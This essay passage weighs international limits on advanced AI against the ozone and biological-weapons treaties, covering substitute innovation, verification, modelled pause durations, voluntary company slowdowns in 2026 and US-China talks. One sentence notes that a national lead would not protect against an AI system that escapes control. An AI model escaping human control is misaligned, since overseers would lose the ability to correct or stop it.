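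### Did the treaty make the substitutes cheap?

According to some accounts, the protocol formalized a change already under way. The Climate Leadership Council writes in *An International Climate Success Story* that American companies were at the forefront of developing alternatives, and that their position led the United States to take charge of the talks.

Dugoua tested this with patents and scientific articles. She tracked 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, and compared them with industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Before 1987, the average substitute appeared in about five patents a year, with no upward trend. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400%. Many patents mention several of the molecules, so some were counted more than once.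 When she counted each patent once and used a different comparison group, the increase was about 135%.

Patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and many came from companies that had never patented one before. This suggests that companies hadn't developed the substitutes secretly and waited for the treaty to create a market, because patents would then have jumped in the months after the signing. However, DuPont and its rival Allied filed some important patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start.

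The study can't fully separate the treaty's effect from the effects of other events. In March 1988 scientists established that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica, which might have led governments to restrict them even without a treaty. Dugoua found similar growth in patents for substitutes that weren't used in consumer goods, so pressure from shoppers is an unlikely explanation. Patents also measure research effort rather than prices. Still, her evidence makes it unlikely that cheap substitutes were already available in 1987. The version published in 2025 keeps the conclusion that the protocol increased innovation.

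In Barrett's theory, large treaties require little more than states would do anyway. Dugoua reconciles her findings with this theory by distinguishing expected from actual costs. Companies thought they could meet the 1987 targets if they invested in research. The treaty made that research worthwhile, the research lowered the cost of further cuts, and governments then agreed to a complete ban.

The United States also had much to gain from the treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Cutting alone would still have brought about $1.4 trillion in benefits. Yet when the agency proposed freezing other uses of CFCs in 1980, American industry blocked it. A treaty was easier for those companies to accept because it also bound their foreign competitors.

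The ozone case shows that states don't have to wait until substitutes are cheap, but it suggests that they need good reason to expect cheap ones soon. They have less reason to expect this for AI. The chemical industry knew which molecules to work on and roughly what they would cost, whereas AI researchers don't agree on which design, if any, would make a very capable system safe.

Many of the substitutes for CFCs were hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase those down as well. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI, cites the move from CFCs to "safer HFC technology" as a precedent. HFCs were safer for the ozone layer, but they also show that a substitute can solve the problem a treaty covers and create another.

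Monitoring was easier for CFCs than it would be for AI, because air samples can reveal CFC emissions but not a company secretly training a dangerous model. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol* describes how US government researchers noticed from air samples in 2018 that the concentration of one CFC was falling more slowly than expected. Other scientists traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

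### Giving up biological weapons

States have also given up weapons without a substitute that does the same thing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. Almost every state has joined.

Countries gave up little by joining the treaty because few armed forces wanted biological weapons. Germs act slowly, are hard to aim, and can drift back onto the attacker's own troops. President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required little more of the United States. The country also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would respond with nuclear weapons if anyone used germs against it. As a substitute deterrent, nuclear weapons were far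 from safe, and most of the treaty's members didn't have them.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Its secret organisation Biopreparat, founded in the early 1970s, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, built anthrax weapons in the 1980s.

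The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and feared they would expose its companies' secrets.

The convention is therefore evidence that restraint can be easy without cheap substitutes if a weapon is of little use, and that a huge secret programme can exist under a ban without verification. AI combines the difficult features of both cases. A data centre, like a germ laboratory, does legitimate and dangerous work with the same equipment, and unlike germ weapons, advanced AI is something that companies and armed forces badly want.

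### Wait, pay or limit

States could wait for safe AI to become cheap, pay to make it cheap sooner, or agree now on limits for dangerous systems and tighten them as safe substitutes become available.

Waiting for safe alternatives to become cheap is risky if it takes as long as it did for solar power. About sixty years passed between Bell Labs' first practical solar cell and the time when solar farms regularly undercut new coal plants. The switch from CFCs to substitutes was faster. Rich countries ended their CFC consumption just over eight years after signing the Montreal Protocol.

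Forecasts for AI vary widely. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast of nearly 2,800 AI researchers was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the technology seeming important, but METR's tests also show rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. A substitute that arrived on solar power's schedule would probably be too late, but one that took eight years might arrive in time if the slower forecasts are right.

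A simple calculation compares the options. Suppose dangerous AI has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year until a safe substitute replaces it. Public money would halve the time until then, and limits would halve the yearly risk. The total chance of disaster would be:

| Course | If the substitute would take 10 years | If it would take 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 18% | 45% |
| Pay to halve the time | 10% | 26% |
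| Agree on limits that halve the yearly risk | 10% | 26% |
| Do both | 5% | 14% |

The inputs are invented, and either paying or limiting could fail. But if either helps at all, waiting is the worst choice, unless the limits delay the safe substitute or the money speeds up dangerous AI.

A great advantage of paying for safe alternatives is that a single government can do it without anyone else's consent, as Germany did for solar power. The sums so far are small. Bengio's LawZero started with about $30 million, whereas Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News. A government that wanted to copy Germany would have to spend far more than LawZero has, partly because a small subsidy may only intensify the AI race.

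Amodei hopes competition can spread safer methods without much public money, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those companies then usually take an interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's own standard is badly inadequate and that by staying in the lead it encourages others to race towards superintelligence. Copying Anthropic makes the industry safer if careful engineering is enough, but the two men disagree about whether it is. If it isn't, a rival that copies Anthropic becomes only a slightly more careful competitor in the same race.

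Others want limits first. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on training AI with more than a set amount of computing power. The MAGIC proposal would let a single international body continue the most advanced research, with an emphasis on safety, while everyone else stopped. It therefore combines a limit with a programme to build the substitute. The United States and China would lead the 2025 draft agreement, which would rely on tracking AI chips because neither side trusts the other.

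### Why a pause on AI gets harder to keep

A pause on AI could become harder to keep over time, unlike the ozone treaty, which became easier to keep as substitutes improved. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows this with a model of two rival countries that draws on nuclear, ozone and climate agreements. If factories keep making chips during the pause, a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up with the most advanced system. For example, if a secret project would need ten months with its current chips, it would need five with twice as many, and the other country would have half as long to notice and respond.

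In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. In one numerical example, the pause lasts about 19 months. Safety research that both sides carry out and can verify extends it to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32. These figures depend on the inputs, but by this reasoning the purpose of a pause is to give the countries a year or two to make safe systems work, and the agreement fails if nobody uses that time. With the invented figures in the table, limits that collapsed after 19 months would cut the ten-year risk only from 18% to 17%. A treaty that also limited the supply of chips could last longer.

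Limits on AI would also work differently from limits on CFCs. Governments tightened the limit on CFCs until it reached zero, because a CFC never becomes harmless. OpenAI proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants them to rise as confidence in safety grows, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A rising limit gives companies a reason to invest in safety, since better safeguards would earn them permission to build more, but it also gives them a reason to exaggerate how good their safeguards are. A treaty could avoid some of that exaggeration by tightening limits on types of system known to be dangerous, while letting companies expand designs that had passed outside tests.

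### How far companies slowed down in 2026

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, always voluntarily. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The free-riding theory predicts such a change when a company expects its rivals to carry on.

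In July, a letter called for "Pacing the Frontier". By August, the technology writer M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, thought development of the most advanced models looked almost paused, though he knew of no formal agreement. In September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI later described the suspension as a "real competitive cost".

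In his September essay, Amodei called for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. Anthropic committed to letting in such evaluators. Later that month, the White House and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that, by Amodei's account, recommended similar steps across the industry.

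On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the delay.

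The pause was only partial. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged in a note that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up some of the lost time. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than a hundred others. That is a real sacrifice, though nobody outside the company can tell how many of these moves Anthropic would have made anyway for the sake of its customers and reputation.

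Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and wants a law that covers risk assessments, compulsory testing, outside evaluators, the speed of self-improvement and the overall pace of development. Under his proposal, as Diario TI describes it, a company that trained a much more capable model could use it in developing further frontier models only for safety work for the first 60 to 90 days. Regulators could extend that period, and could block the training or release of models that passed a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no figures for those levels. Like the first Montreal target, the waiting period is modest, would be binding, and could become stricter later.

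OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues that society must limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that shared standards would stop cautious developers from falling behind less careful ones. This is an explicit argument about free-riding, and OpenAI made it just after it had accepted the disadvantages of acting alone.

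Agreeing on the thresholds would be difficult. The Montreal Protocol could set its limits in tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't specify what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

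Companies may not be able to solve this among themselves, because a court could treat competitors that agree to slow down as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law would remove the antitrust risk.

Critics suspect that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, also rejects a slowdown. Semafor's Reed Albergotti points out that a slower race would save the leading laboratories a lot of money. These motives are a good reason to have an independent body write the rules, but they don't show that the danger is invented, just as DuPont's hope of selling substitutes for CFCs didn't show that CFCs were harmless.

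### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention exchanging views on risks and benefits but set no limits on what either country may build.

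Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails. The only specific commitment Bessent described afterwards was that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Chinese state media for Xi's remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

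Each side probably gives up little by making this commitment, since few generals want a computer to decide whether to start a war. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. Three days before the summit, his government further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

The American government rejects deeper restraint for now. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Trump said in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely good and that the United States would not allow any global regulation that might control or restrain it. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead might protect the United States against a Chinese cyberattack, but it would not protect against an American system that escapes control. Amodei also thinks that stopping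 AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. But he believes the United States can slow down without losing its lead, as long as it keeps the best chips away from China.

An agreement only to talk can still lead to restrictions. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments mainly to research on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals two years later. But the governments that met in Vienna had also agreed to keep negotiating limits on CFCs, whereas Trump has ruled out international limits on AI.
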